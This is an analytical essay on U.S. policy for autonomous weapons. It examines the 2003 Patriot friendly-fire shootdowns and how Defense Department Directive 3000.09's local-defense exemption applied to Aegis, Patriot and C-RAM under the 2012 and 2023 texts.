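Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one for every 20,500, which helps explain why crews trusted the software. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report on how the Army had fitted Patriot to its operators, counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. An operator could watch the computer classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still face a serious chance that its next recommendation to shoot was wrong.

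Training made this worse. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied." Hawley's 2007 report quotes the board of inquiry's criticism of "rote drills" in place of "high-level judgment." It also describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified some tracks, but this did not reach the training courses.

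Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the Army in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode, and the shootdowns proved him right. But his account of trust and training closely matches that of the Defense Science Board's task force, which conducted its own inquiry and had less reason to defend his prediction.

The automation also did much of what the Army wanted. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success." Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that stopped more launches might have saved the two aircraft, but it might also have let a missile through.

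### Whether new procedures restored control

The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had already used lessons from the war to improve Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, and that it would keep refining the system. The task force proposed "more operator involvement and control," supported by new displays and training.

Hawley's later account partly supports the Army. By 2017, the Army had accepted that the system was not always right and had added oversight of decisions to fire. Crews trained on incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classification of a track. After the second shootdown, the Air Force had barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

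The Air Force's restriction gave people control over whether Patriot fired. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the restriction effectively took Patriot "out of the fight." Patriot fired no more missiles in that phase of the war, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The absence of a third shootdown is therefore weak evidence of how well the new arrangement would have worked during an attack.

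Hawley was less impressed by the training. He wrote that the Army had not made its courses substantially longer and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He called an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system." Patriot had for years been required to have "positive human control," but Hawley found that decision makers thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" met the requirement.

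These judgments, made by one expert in 2017, suggest that the new procedures did more to settle who could authorize a launch than to help a crew recognize a bad one in the seconds available. The Army may have improved since then.

More human involvement would not have fully solved the problem. In a third incident during the 2003 invasion, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. In its chapter on operators, *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on automation in air defense, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside the destruction of three airliners. One was Iran Air Flight 655, which the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's captain authorized the launch after crew members reported that the airliner was descending toward the ship, although the Aegis data showed it climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites both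 *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents. If so, some apparent failures by operators to intervene began with decisions made years earlier about what operators would see.

Hawley thinks automatic mode is necessary in a saturation attack, when a crew that distrusts the system and controls it too closely could be overwhelmed. He objects that the Army used automatic mode in skies full of friendly aircraft, and that Patriot gave crews few ways to influence an engagement without leaving that mode.

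### From "human operator" to "operator"

The 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" in all these definitions, but it defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system."

Some accounts of the revision treat the missing word as a loosening of the rules. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article published by the Brazilian Center for International Relations, makes the most detailed case for this view. It argues that the change could allow operators that are not human. "Person" can have a wider meaning in law, and a US statute on intercepting communications defines it to include corporations. A corporation could let software make its decisions, so a human might switch on the company's software, which would then activate the weapon. The article also cites a proposal on autonomous weapons that the United States and five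 other countries submitted at UN talks in March 2023. It takes the proposal's use of "human operators" to imply that there could be non-human ones.

Scharre had already dismissed the idea, writing that there was "no need to worry about bots controlling bots!" The directive's text supports his view. Its glossary defines terms for the purposes of the directive, so a definition from a wiretapping law has little bearing on them. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," and the people who operate weapons must do so with care and in accordance with the law of war. It would be very odd to apply these duties to a program or a corporation. The article accepts that artificial intelligence has no legal personality under US law. Its argument works better as a reason to restore the word, which would do no harm, than as an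 account of what the directive permits.

Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of several references to "control" and to a new definition of "unintended engagement." It noted that "human" had also been removed but did not object to that, and it quoted the definition of an operator as a person. The 2012 text, for example, called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," a phrase the 2023 version omits. Human Rights Watch considers "control" the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

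The objection has some merit for autonomous weapons generally, because a commander can exercise judgment before an attack and then be unable to stop it. It is weaker for supervised weapons, because their definition still requires the ability to "intervene and terminate engagements." That ability is a physical power whether or not the directive calls it control. Under the 2023 text, designers must also still guard against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system."

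The 2023 definition of an operator as a person would matter most if the department wanted software to supervise a weapon. A program that monitored Phalanx could order it to hold fire within milliseconds, and so might stop a mistaken burst that no human could. The program would not be an operator under that definition, so a weapon that only software could stop would be autonomous but not operator-supervised. If programs did count as operators, even the fastest weapon could pass the test for supervision with nobody watching.

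## The local-defense exemption tested on Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM

Paragraph 4.c.(2) of the 2012 directive contains the local-defense exemption. It allows forces to use human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets," and only "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon must also provide static defense of "manned installations" or onboard defense of "manned platforms."

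A weapon must meet all of these conditions to avoid senior review. The glossary defines "regression testing" and "state transition matrix," two terms from software engineering, but not "local," "static," "time-critical," "saturation" or "installation." Whether Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM qualify therefore depends partly on how one interprets these undefined terms.

### What the conditions mean

Of the exemption's conditions, Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM meet the supervision condition most easily, because their crews can order them to stop. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) conceded that operators may be too slow to prevent an inappropriate engagement but can still "terminate further functioning of the system." Scharre had led the drafting of the directive, so this is good evidence that the drafters judged supervision over a series of engagements rather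 than shot by shot.

The exclusion of human targets is harder to apply because Aegis and Patriot can shoot down crewed aircraft, and anyone who fires at one expects to kill the people inside. One could therefore argue that an automatic mode used against aircraft selects humans as targets. The 2012 wording gives this argument a little support. The directive's next paragraph exempts jamming only against "materiel targets," the military's term for equipment. The drafters did not use that term for supervised weapons, which might mean they wanted a different rule.

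They probably did not. The 2023 text uses "materiel targets" in both places, and Scharre writes that the substance of the exemption stayed the same. He counts aircraft as objects, as he and Horowitz did in 2015. On this reading, the exclusion rules out a gun that fires by itself at soldiers approaching a fence but permits a missile system that fires by itself at a crewed bomber. The Navy built Aegis partly to fight Soviet bombers, which fits this reading.

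However, it means that this condition does not protect people in aircraft. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (over Ukraine in 2014) and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (near Tehran in 2020), which killed 764 people in total. People decided to fire in each case, but an automatic weapon that made the same mistake would have complied with the exclusion, because it would have selected an aircraft. A stricter reading would presumably still allow missiles as targets, so it would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, which Patriot's computer had classified as a missile.

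"Local" could describe how far the weapon reaches or how close it is to what it protects. If it refers to reach, Phalanx is local and Patriot is doubtful. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) uses Phalanx as its example of short-range air defense and Patriot as its example of long-range. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometers in every direction covers about 7 square kilometers, while a missile battery that can hit aircraft 70 kilometers away across a 120-degree sector covers about 5,100.

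"Local" seems to refer to what the weapon protects, since the word modifies "defense" and the paragraph goes on to list the things a weapon may defend. On this reading, an Aegis ship that destroys a missile 40 kilometers away is still defending locally, because the missile was heading for the ship. If "local" instead limited the distance of the intercept, a ship able to stop a missile at 40 kilometers would, oddly, have to let it come much closer to keep the exemption.

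The words "time-critical" and "saturation" describe the attack, and the earlier figures can give them a rough meaning. Let *T* be the time from when the system has a usable track until it can no longer fire, *s* the time an operator needs to decide on one target, and *n* the number of incoming weapons. An attack is time-critical if *T* is shorter than *s*, and a saturation attack if *n* × *s* is longer than *T*. If *s* is 15 seconds and a ship has 38 seconds to launch against subsonic missiles, an operator can decide on two of them but not three. Against the faster missile, the ship has only 5 seconds, so even one is time-critical.

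Aircraft can leave the operator time to decide on each target. If a system begins tracking aircraft at 100 kilometers, they approach at 250 meters per second, and the system must fire before they come within 25 kilometers, the operator has 300 seconds, enough to decide on 20 aircraft one at a time. Using an automatic mode against a single aircraft at that distance is therefore hard to justify under the exemption, even if the aircraft is certainly hostile.

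Under any definition of this kind, *s* depends on the crew and its equipment. If a confusing display raises *s* from 15 seconds to 40, a single subsonic missile becomes a time-critical attack. A crew with poor training or a bad display would qualify for the exemption more often than a well-trained crew with a good display. The drafters surely did not want this, but the 2012 text does not specify whose reaction time counts.

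The exemption also covers only "attempted" attacks, so someone must be trying to attack before the weapon intercepts anything. It does not cover shooting down aircraft merely because they might attack later.

The last condition concerns location. An installation does not move, so "static" is redundant unless it describes the weapon. Even then, it allows wheeled weapons such as Patriot, which must stop and set up before firing. For ships and vehicles, the defense must be "onboard." The 2012 glossary defines an unmanned platform as one without the human operator "physically onboard," which suggests that a platform counts as manned only if the weapon's operator is on it.

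Scharre reads the 2012 exemption as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as people, whether it defends an installation or a platform. The purpose was to let them shut it down by hand. Scharre and Horowitz explained in 2015 that crews next to the weapon can use "hardware-level overrides" after a software malfunction or cyberattack. The word "onboard" supports his reading for platforms. For installations, the text does not specify how close the weapon must be to people, so his reading depends on the words "local" and "static" and on his knowledge of what the drafters intended.

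### The three systems, condition by condition

The table applies the 2012 conditions to the systems' automatic modes. When an operator selects each target, the systems are exempt as semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of what they are defending.

| Condition | C-RAM guarding a base | Aegis defending its own ship | Aegis defending another ship | Patriot guarding an air base | Patriot covering a city or advancing troops |
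|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not select people as targets | Yes | Yes, if crewed aircraft count as objects | Yes, if crewed aircraft count as objects | Yes, if crewed aircraft count as objects | Yes, if crewed aircraft count as objects |
| Local defense | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Doubtful |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes | Yes for most missiles; doubtful for a lone aircraft | Yes for most missiles; doubtful for a lone aircraft | Yes for ballistic missiles; doubtful for a lone aircraft | Yes for ballistic missiles; doubtful for a lone aircraft |
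| Static defense of a manned installation, or onboard defense of a manned platform | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Probably | No, on the ordinary meaning |
| Exempt from senior review | Yes | Yes, against missiles | Uncertain | Probably, against ballistic missiles | Probably not |

C-RAM clearly fits the exemption. Rockets and mortar rounds carry no people and arrive within seconds, and the gun sits on a parked trailer inside the base it protects. The text does not require the installation to be military, so a C-RAM gun guarding an embassy would qualify too. Scharre and Horowitz do not mention C-RAM by name, but they place short-range defenses against rockets and mortars in the supervised category. They give the Dutch Goalkeeper as their example and list Phalanx separately. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* cites the Army's name for the C-RAM gun, the Land-Based Phalanx Weapon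 System.

There has been some disagreement over how the policy applies to defenses against small drones. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy did not allow "a human out of the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen, says that no such rule exists and that the directive expressly exempts this kind of autonomy from senior review.

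Allen is right that the directive contains no such ban, but the exemption is narrower than he suggests. It covers only supervised weapons, while "out of the loop" usually refers to weapons that nobody supervises. The attack must also be time-critical or a saturation attack. A drone that flies at 50 meters per second and first appears on radar at 5 kilometers takes 100 seconds to arrive. An operator who needs 15 seconds for each decision could deal with six such drones in that time, so a defense against 20 would qualify, but a defense against one or two might not.

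Aegis qualifies for the exemption when it defends its own ship against missiles. So does Phalanx, which Horowitz says needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive." His conclusion is sound for a gun that reaches about a mile, but his reason is broader than the exemption, which does not cover all defensive weapons. Paragraph 4.c.(2) would not cover a purely defensive missile system that protected a distant city, or one that no operator could stop.

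The Navy also built Aegis to protect other ships, especially aircraft carriers, and this use fits the 2012 wording less well. On 9 October 2016, the destroyer *Mason* fired three interceptors at cruise missiles launched from Yemen, defending both itself and a nearby support ship, *Ponce*. If the crew had used an automatic mode, protecting *Mason* would have been onboard defense, but *Ponce* was a different platform. "Onboard defense of manned platforms" more naturally means that each platform defends itself, and Scharre's reading supports this, though the phrase could also be read to require only that the defending weapon be on board some crewed ship. The department added networked defense to the exemption in 2023, which suggests that the old wording did not clearly cover it.

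A crew would find a strict rule hard to follow. Suppose a carrier is 10 kilometers from an Aegis ship, at right angles to the path of a missile heading for the Aegis ship. The directions from the missile to the two ships differ by about 3 degrees when it is 200 kilometers away and by about 22 degrees when it is 25 kilometers away. At long range the crew often cannot tell which ship the missile will hit, and the missile's seeker may switch from one to the other. An Aegis ship that fires early can reasonably say it is defending itself. This argument helps a crew in an actual attack more than it helps the Navy, because the exemption depends on the intended use, and the Navy plainly intended Aegis to defend the carrier as well.

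Patriot is the hardest of the three to classify. Scharre and Horowitz group it with Aegis as a supervised system and write that all the systems in that category defend "human-occupied bases or vehicles." They add that automated missile defenses can also protect civilian populations, but their next paragraph again mentions only occupied vehicles and installations. Their description closely follows the directive's wording. It shows how the directive's lead drafter understood the exemption, but not whether the Army has used Patriot only in that way.

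A battery at an air base, set to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, probably qualifies for the exemption. A missile with a range of 300 kilometers is in flight for about four minutes, and the radar can track it for only part of that time. The base is a staffed installation. The battery may stand some distance away, with its launchers apart from the control station, so Scharre's requirement that weapon and people be in the same place has to be read loosely. The purpose of the requirement is easier to satisfy, since the battery's own crew can shut it down by hand.

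The case for the exemption weakens if the same battery also fires automatically at aircraft, because a lone aircraft usually leaves time for a decision. It weakens further when the battery follows an army on the move, as Patriot batteries did during the advance on Baghdad in 2003. Troops in the field are not an installation, and a missile launcher several kilometers behind their vehicles is not an onboard defense. It is more plausible to argue that the battery is defending itself, as the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were doing.

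Defending cities is an even clearer problem for the exemption. In US military usage, an installation is a base, camp, depot or similar site, which excludes cities such as Tel Aviv and Riyadh, which Patriots defended in 1991. On 4 December 2012, less than two weeks after Carter signed the directive, NATO agreed to send Patriots to Turkey to protect the country's population and territory against missiles from Syria. US batteries deployed near the city of Gaziantep early the next year. If they were set to fire automatically in defense of the city, that use fell outside the literal terms of the exemption, although defending the army base where the batteries stood would have qualified.

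The directive did not prevent the deployment. The crews could have selected each target, which would have made the use semi-autonomous, or the three senior officials could have approved automatic fire. CSIS reported in 2022 that no part of the department had ever sought senior review, which makes approval unlikely. Commanders may have relied on operators to select targets, read "installations" broadly, or never considered the question.

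### Why none of the three went through senior review

Horowitz says Phalanx was not reviewed because it is used defensively. Timing alone would also have exempted the versions of Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM in service in November 2012, because they were already past both stages that trigger a review.

The 2012 directive has no clause for weapons already in service, so it neither exempts them as a group nor requires a retrospective review. This leaves a gap in the duties of combatant commanders, who must use weapons consistently with, among other things, the weapons' "approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems." Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM could not have had such an approval in 2012, because the department had only just created the categories. The directive still applies to these systems because its scope includes the "employment" of weapons as well as their development and fielding.

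The exemption applies for as long as the department intends a weapon for the exempt use, and it extends to new models. The dates exempt only versions that had already passed both stages. C-RAM guarding a base qualifies on both grounds. The Army did not have to submit its existing Patriots for review even if it meant them to protect cities, but only because of their age. A new missile system with the same automatic mode and purpose would have needed approval at both stages.

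Some systems that protect armored vehicles could avoid approval before fielding only through the local-defense exemption. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz listed two American systems still in development, Iron Curtain and Quick Kill, which detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and destroy it before it hits the vehicle. Neither had been fielded by 2012, so their dates did not excuse them from approval. They are, however, intended for onboard defense of a crewed vehicle, and the attack is certainly time-critical, since a grenade traveling at 300 meters per second from a launcher 100 meters away arrives in a third of a second. The crew cannot stop any single engagement, so the systems meet the supervision condition only if being able to switch them off between engagements is enough.

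Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of Aegis, began operating in Romania in 2016, so it also reached the fielding stage after the directive. The site is stationary and has a crew, but its purpose is to protect NATO territory in Europe from ballistic missiles, not just itself. An automatic mode for that purpose would fit the 2012 exemption poorly. Aegis Ashore needed no senior review, most likely because operators can select the targets. A missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers is in flight for more than ten minutes, which leaves time for a person to decide.

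The 2012 directive is less clear about upgrades. A ship from the 1990s may receive new Aegis software that ranks and engages targets differently. The directive requires more testing after such a change, but it does not define when a changed weapon counts as a new one that must go through both approval stages. This hardly matters when a ship is defending itself, because the upgraded system would be exempt anyway. Where the exemption is doubtful or does not apply, the distinction could determine whether three senior officials ever review the weapon. The 2023 revision covers modifications in more detail.

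### Using a defensive weapon to attack

The directive's limits on use apply to old weapons too. The 2012 text requires combatant commanders to make sure that weapons are not "employed or modified to operate" outside the exempt uses without specific approval from the three officials. The rule has no starting date and makes no exception for weapons already in service. The directive restricts a Phalanx or an Aegis ship that the Navy fielded decades earlier mainly through this rule.

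Suppose an Aegis destroyer sails toward an enemy coast to close an airfield 100 kilometers away. The crew enters a rule that makes the system fire automatically at any aircraft taking off from that airfield. The crew is watching and can stop an engagement, and the targets are aircraft. But the aircraft may be transports, or fighters leaving for another front, so the system is not intercepting an attempted attack or defending the ship. The use is not semi-autonomous either, because the operator has chosen only a class of target. The combatant commander would need approval before the destroyer could operate this way.

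The procedure for getting that approval is somewhat unclear because the rule for commanders refers to the paragraph that requires approval before formal development and again before fielding, two stages Aegis passed long ago. The sensible reading is that the three officials must approve the new use before it starts.

Just Security concludes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorize deploying offensive fully autonomous weapons, though it notes that the department has never said so directly. The airfield example supports only the weaker conclusion that the directive does not forbid the attack and that the department could authorize it without changing the policy.

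The commander could also avoid the requirement by changing the mode. If an operator selects each aircraft as it takes off, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and the destroyer can close the same airfield with the same missiles without approval from outside the ordinary chain of command. The requirement therefore restricts only automatic target selection in an attack. This hinders the commander little when aircraft take off one at a time, but a good deal when 30 take off together.

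In the reverse situation, which is also common, a destroyer may be launching cruise missiles at targets on land while its defenses are in automatic mode against anti-ship missiles. The ship's mission is offensive, but the exemption still applies because it depends on what the automatic mode is used for, which here is onboard defense.

Modification raises the same issue. Scharre gives the example of Aegis installed on an uncrewed vessel. Under the 2012 text, the system would have needed senior approval even if it only defended the vessel. The software and missiles could be identical to those on a destroyer, but the vessel would not be a "manned platform," and nobody would be on board to cut the firing circuit.

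A crew can move gradually from plain self-defense toward the attack on the airfield by changing the rules it enters. The rules might first cover only fast, low objects heading straight for the ship, then unidentified aircraft within 20 kilometers, and later those within 100 kilometers. At 20 kilometers, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second is 80 seconds away, and a crew that fears a missile launch can still claim to be responding to an attempted attack. At 100 kilometers, the aircraft is nearly seven minutes away and may only be passing. Somewhere between these distances the ship stops defending itself and starts closing the airspace around it, but the 2012 text does not give a distance.

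## What the 2023 revision changed for defensive weapons

The 2012 text clearly exempted an Aegis ship in automatic mode from senior review when it defended itself against missiles, but was less clear about whether the exemption applied when it defended the carrier beside it. The 2023 revision largely resolved that doubt in favor of exemption. It also exempted the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which had previously required review. But weapons with an automatic mode could no longer use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

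### The two lists side by side

The table compares the exemptions and review triggers in the Department of Defense's 2012 text with those in its 2023 text.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt; on uncrewed platforms, they must not select new targets if communications fail | Exempt only if no mode is intended to be autonomous; no specific rule on failed communications | Tighter for weapons with several modes, but one safety rule is gone |
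| Supervised defense of installations | "Static defense of manned installations" | Static defense of installations "with personnel," including networked defense | Looser |
| Supervised defense of crewed platforms | Onboard defense only | Onboard defense, networked defense or both | Looser |
| What supervised defensive weapons may target | Anything except humans | Materiel targets | Clearer |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not exempt | Exempt against materiel targets if the vehicles are "operationally deployed" | New exemption |
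| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets | Exempt | Exempt | Practically none |
| Weapons outside the list | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need review | Autonomous weapons need review, including those that also have semi-autonomous modes | Clearer |
| Modified weapons | More testing, but no specific rule on review | Review, unless the use is exempt or an earlier approval covers it | Tighter |

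The 2023 wording on targets mostly removes the argument that firing automatically at a crewed bomber means selecting the people inside it as targets. It uses the definition of "materiel" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms: the items needed to equip, operate and support military activities. A bomber fits that definition whether or not it has a crew.

The change from "manned" to "with onboard personnel" slightly widens the range of platforms covered. The 2012 glossary treated a platform as unmanned if its operator was not on it. The 2023 exemption requires only that people be on board, so a remotely steered boat carrying a squad of marines now counts as a crewed platform even if none of them can operate its weapon.

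The revision also added a one-page flow chart that turns the exemptions into yes-or-no questions. Scharre called it "very helpful!" But the chart shortens the policy's wording, omitting "local" from the question about defending crewed platforms and installations and "operationally deployed" from the question about uncrewed vehicles. Its title describes it only as a way to "help determine" whether a weapon needs review, so the policy paragraphs should prevail. Still, a program office that relied on the chart alone could exempt a long-range missile system without checking whether the defense was local.

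### Weapons with more than one mode

The 2012 text did not explain how to classify a weapon that could switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous operation. The Army could have called Patriot semi-autonomous because an operator usually orders each launch. Since 2023, a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if it is "without any modes of operation" that the department intends to be autonomous. Aegis and Patriot both have such modes, so they have to qualify as defensive weapons instead.

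The 2023 revision matters for weapons whose automatic mode is intended for a use outside the local-defense exemption. For example, the Army can no longer avoid review of a Patriot battery set to defend a city by pointing out that the battery also has a semi-automatic mode. The exemption still covers Aegis if the Navy intends its automatic mode only for defending crewed ships against urgent missile attacks. Scharre, who uses these two systems as his examples, reads the new wording to mean that a weapon with an autonomous mode "must be reviewed," which is too strong unless qualified by that exemption.

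C-RAM is exempt whether or not the Army intends to use automatic fire. If the Army intends always to keep an operator in the firing sequence, none of the gun's modes is intended to be autonomous. If it intends to use automatic fire, the gun is exempt because it protects a base from rockets and mortar rounds.

If applied strictly, the 2023 wording would require special approval for a use of Aegis that did not need it before. Under the 2012 text, a destroyer could close an enemy airfield without special approval if an operator selected each aircraft to be attacked. Under the 2023 text, the ship's combat system does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption because it has an automatic mode, and closing an airfield does not count as local defense. The combatant commander would need approval from three senior officials to fire missiles, even at targets that a person had selected.

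The drafters probably did not intend this. Aegis ships have worked this way since the 1980s, and the rule would burden the use over which people have the most control. A better reading applies the list to each mode separately, so that the automatic mode must stay within the defensive exemptions while the crew can use the semi-automatic mode for any lawful purpose. The directive would be clearer if it stated this. The flow chart doesn't settle the question, because its only test is whether the department intends to use the weapon solely as a semi-autonomous one.

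### Modifying an old weapon

The revision also addresses upgrades, which the 2012 text had left vague. A weapon that has passed senior review must repeat both stages if a later version differs so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The relevant differences are in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments and targets, and in the countermeasures that the department expects an enemy to use. Scharre calls this paragraph "particularly consequential." This requirement had little effect on existing defenses at first, because Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM had never gone through senior review.

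A separate rule covers weapons that the three officials have never approved. If the department modifies one of these and the result is an autonomous weapon, the modified weapon needs senior review unless its intended use is exempt. New Aegis software that chooses among incoming missiles more quickly therefore needs no senior review if the Navy intends the automatic mode for defending ships against urgent attacks. New Patriot software intended to defend a city automatically would need review, even though the original Patriot did not because of its age.

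The rule for weapons that never had a review is stricter than the rule for weapons already approved, because it does not require the change to be substantial. Read literally, it would require three senior officials to review even a minor correction to that city-defense software, while a weapon they had already approved could receive the same correction without another review. In practice, a small correction might avoid the review required before what the directive calls formal development, because it might never reach that stage, which in smaller programs begins after a preliminary design review. The approval required before fielding would be harder to avoid.

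Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that the update requires existing systems to undergo review if a modification adds autonomous functions, even after years of service. She does not mention the exemptions, which determine whether most defensive weapons need review. Human Rights Watch suggests that the new rules respond to the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because forces had first used them unarmed, for surveillance.

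The rules would cover a surveillance drone that gained an automatic mode for attacking vehicles, but not an uncrewed patrol boat that gained an automatic gun for its own protection, because the same revision exempts that use. The critics' complaint therefore still applies to such a boat.

### Defending a ship or base from somewhere else

Scharre understood the 2012 exemption to require people in the same place as the weapon. The 2023 text adds "networked" defense for crewed platforms. For installations, it explicitly includes networked defense where the weapon "is not co-located with the installation." Scharre writes that the change "expands the set of supervised autonomous weapons that are permitted."

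This makes the case of an Aegis ship defending another ship much easier. Under the 2023 text, *Mason* could probably have defended *Ponce* in an automatic mode without senior review. This is uncertain because the directive does not define "networked." The word might cover any weapon located away from what it protects, or only a weapon that exchanges data with the other ship. The phrase about installations suggests the first meaning, and warships that sail together usually share radar tracks, so most real cases would fit both meanings.

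Shared tracks also affect whether an attack is time-critical. Suppose a destroyer is 10 kilometers from a carrier, and a missile flying at 300 meters per second approaches the carrier from the opposite side. The radar horizon is 24.7 kilometers, as before, so the destroyer's radar first detects the missile when it is 14.7 kilometers from the carrier. To hit the missile 5 kilometers from the carrier with an interceptor that averages 900 meters per second, the destroyer must launch within about 16 seconds of detecting it, which is enough time for one 15-second decision. If the carrier has a similar radar and passes its track to the destroyer, the destroyer has about 49 seconds, enough for three decisions.

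A network lets one ship defend another. It also gives operators more time, which weakens the case for automatic fire. By the rough test used earlier, two such missiles would be a saturation attack for a destroyer relying on its own radar but not for one with the carrier's data. The directive does not specify whether to take the better data into account when deciding if an attack is a saturation attack.

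Networked defense makes the word "local" less restrictive. If the launcher can be elsewhere on the network, "local" can hardly require it to be next to what it protects. The word may still require the interception to happen fairly near the defended ship or base, but the text gives no distance.

Under the 2023 revision, a Patriot battery several kilometers behind an armored column can also count as a networked defense of those vehicles, since they are platforms with people on board. Before the revision, it did not count because it was not an onboard defense. The exemption does not clearly cover infantry on foot, who are neither a platform nor an installation. The revision also changed nothing for cities, so a Patriot battery defending Gaziantep automatically would still be protecting something the exemption does not list.

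The exemption also now covers a remote battery that protects a base. For example, an air base might put a radar and a missile launcher on a hill 6 kilometers away to shoot down drones, with nobody at the launcher and an operator watching from the base. On Scharre's reading, this would have needed senior review under the 2012 text. It is exempt under the 2023 text if the attack is urgent or large enough. If a radar at the base detects drones at 5 kilometers and they fly at 50 meters per second, the operator has 100 seconds, enough to decide on six drones. The hill radar adds 6 kilometers of warning on that side, which gives the operator 220 seconds, enough to decide on 14. With the hill radar, the base would therefore need to face a larger attack to justify automatic fire.

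Such a launcher may also stand outside the base, on an ally's land. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked whether the department had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He warned that an accident that hurt allied troops or local civilians could cause US forces to lose the use of bases, and that an adversary might therefore try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He was writing about the rewrite that the White House ordered in June 2026, but his concern also applies to the remote weapons that the department exempted in 2023.

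### When communications fail

An operator 6 kilometers from a launcher can stop it only if the communications link works. The 2012 text had one explicit rule about lost links, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. A drone whose operator had chosen one truck could still attack that truck, but not a different one. A weapon that did not meet this requirement was not exempt from senior review.

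The omission of this rule in 2023 matters mainly for design mistakes, since a drone meant to find new targets after losing contact would not count as semi-autonomous anyway. Suppose a drone's seeker sometimes jumps to a second truck when the signal drops, although nobody intended it to. The drone is still semi-autonomous, because that definition depends on intent, but its design would have broken the 2012 rule. Since 2023, the department has had to rely on more general requirements, such as the duties to minimize failures and to design weapons that stop or request further input if they cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. An engineer can check compliance with the old rule by cutting the link and watching what the drone does, but the general requirements are less clear about exactly what it must do at that moment.

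The old rule never applied to supervised autonomous weapons. It did not need to while Scharre's co-location requirement held, because people near the weapon could shut it down. Breaking Defense concluded from the removal of that requirement that if the network fails and no supervisor is on site, "the weapon is still allowed to fire." The article adds that this could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, or kill people if a technical fault set the weapon off.

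The directive contains no such permission, and its definitions weigh against one. To be exempt, a weapon must be one that operators can stop even "in the event of a weapon system failure," and the glossary lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure. A launcher that keeps choosing targets after its only link fails, with nobody close enough to switch it off, does not fit the exemption well. For a brief interruption, it might be enough to argue that the link is not part of the weapon, or that a few unsupervised shots are not an unacceptable level of damage. Those arguments are weak for a launcher that nobody can reach for an hour.

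Designers can meet the definition in several ways, such as adding a backup link, posting a guard with a switch, or building the launcher to fire only while it receives a regular signal from the operator. Without a safeguard, a launcher that can fire every 4 seconds could fire seven or eight interceptors during a 30-second link failure, and nobody could stop it. If the launcher requires a signal at least every 2 seconds, it can fire at most one more after the link fails. But an enemy who can jam that signal can also switch off the base's defense just before an attack, so some commanders would rather let the launcher keep operating without the signal.

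The directive leaves this choice to the people who design and approve the weapon. The Senate committee's draft defense act of June 2026 would limit that choice. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require weapons to have ways for operators to intervene in or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A launcher with a single radio link and no way to shut it down on site would have trouble meeting those requirements.

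### A robot that defends itself

In 2023, the department added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect "operationally deployed" uncrewed vehicles and vessels by firing at equipment. It covers Scharre's example of Aegis on an uncrewed vessel. The exemption mostly anticipated future weapons. Breaking Defense reported that year that even the most advanced programs, including the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships, were still experimental.

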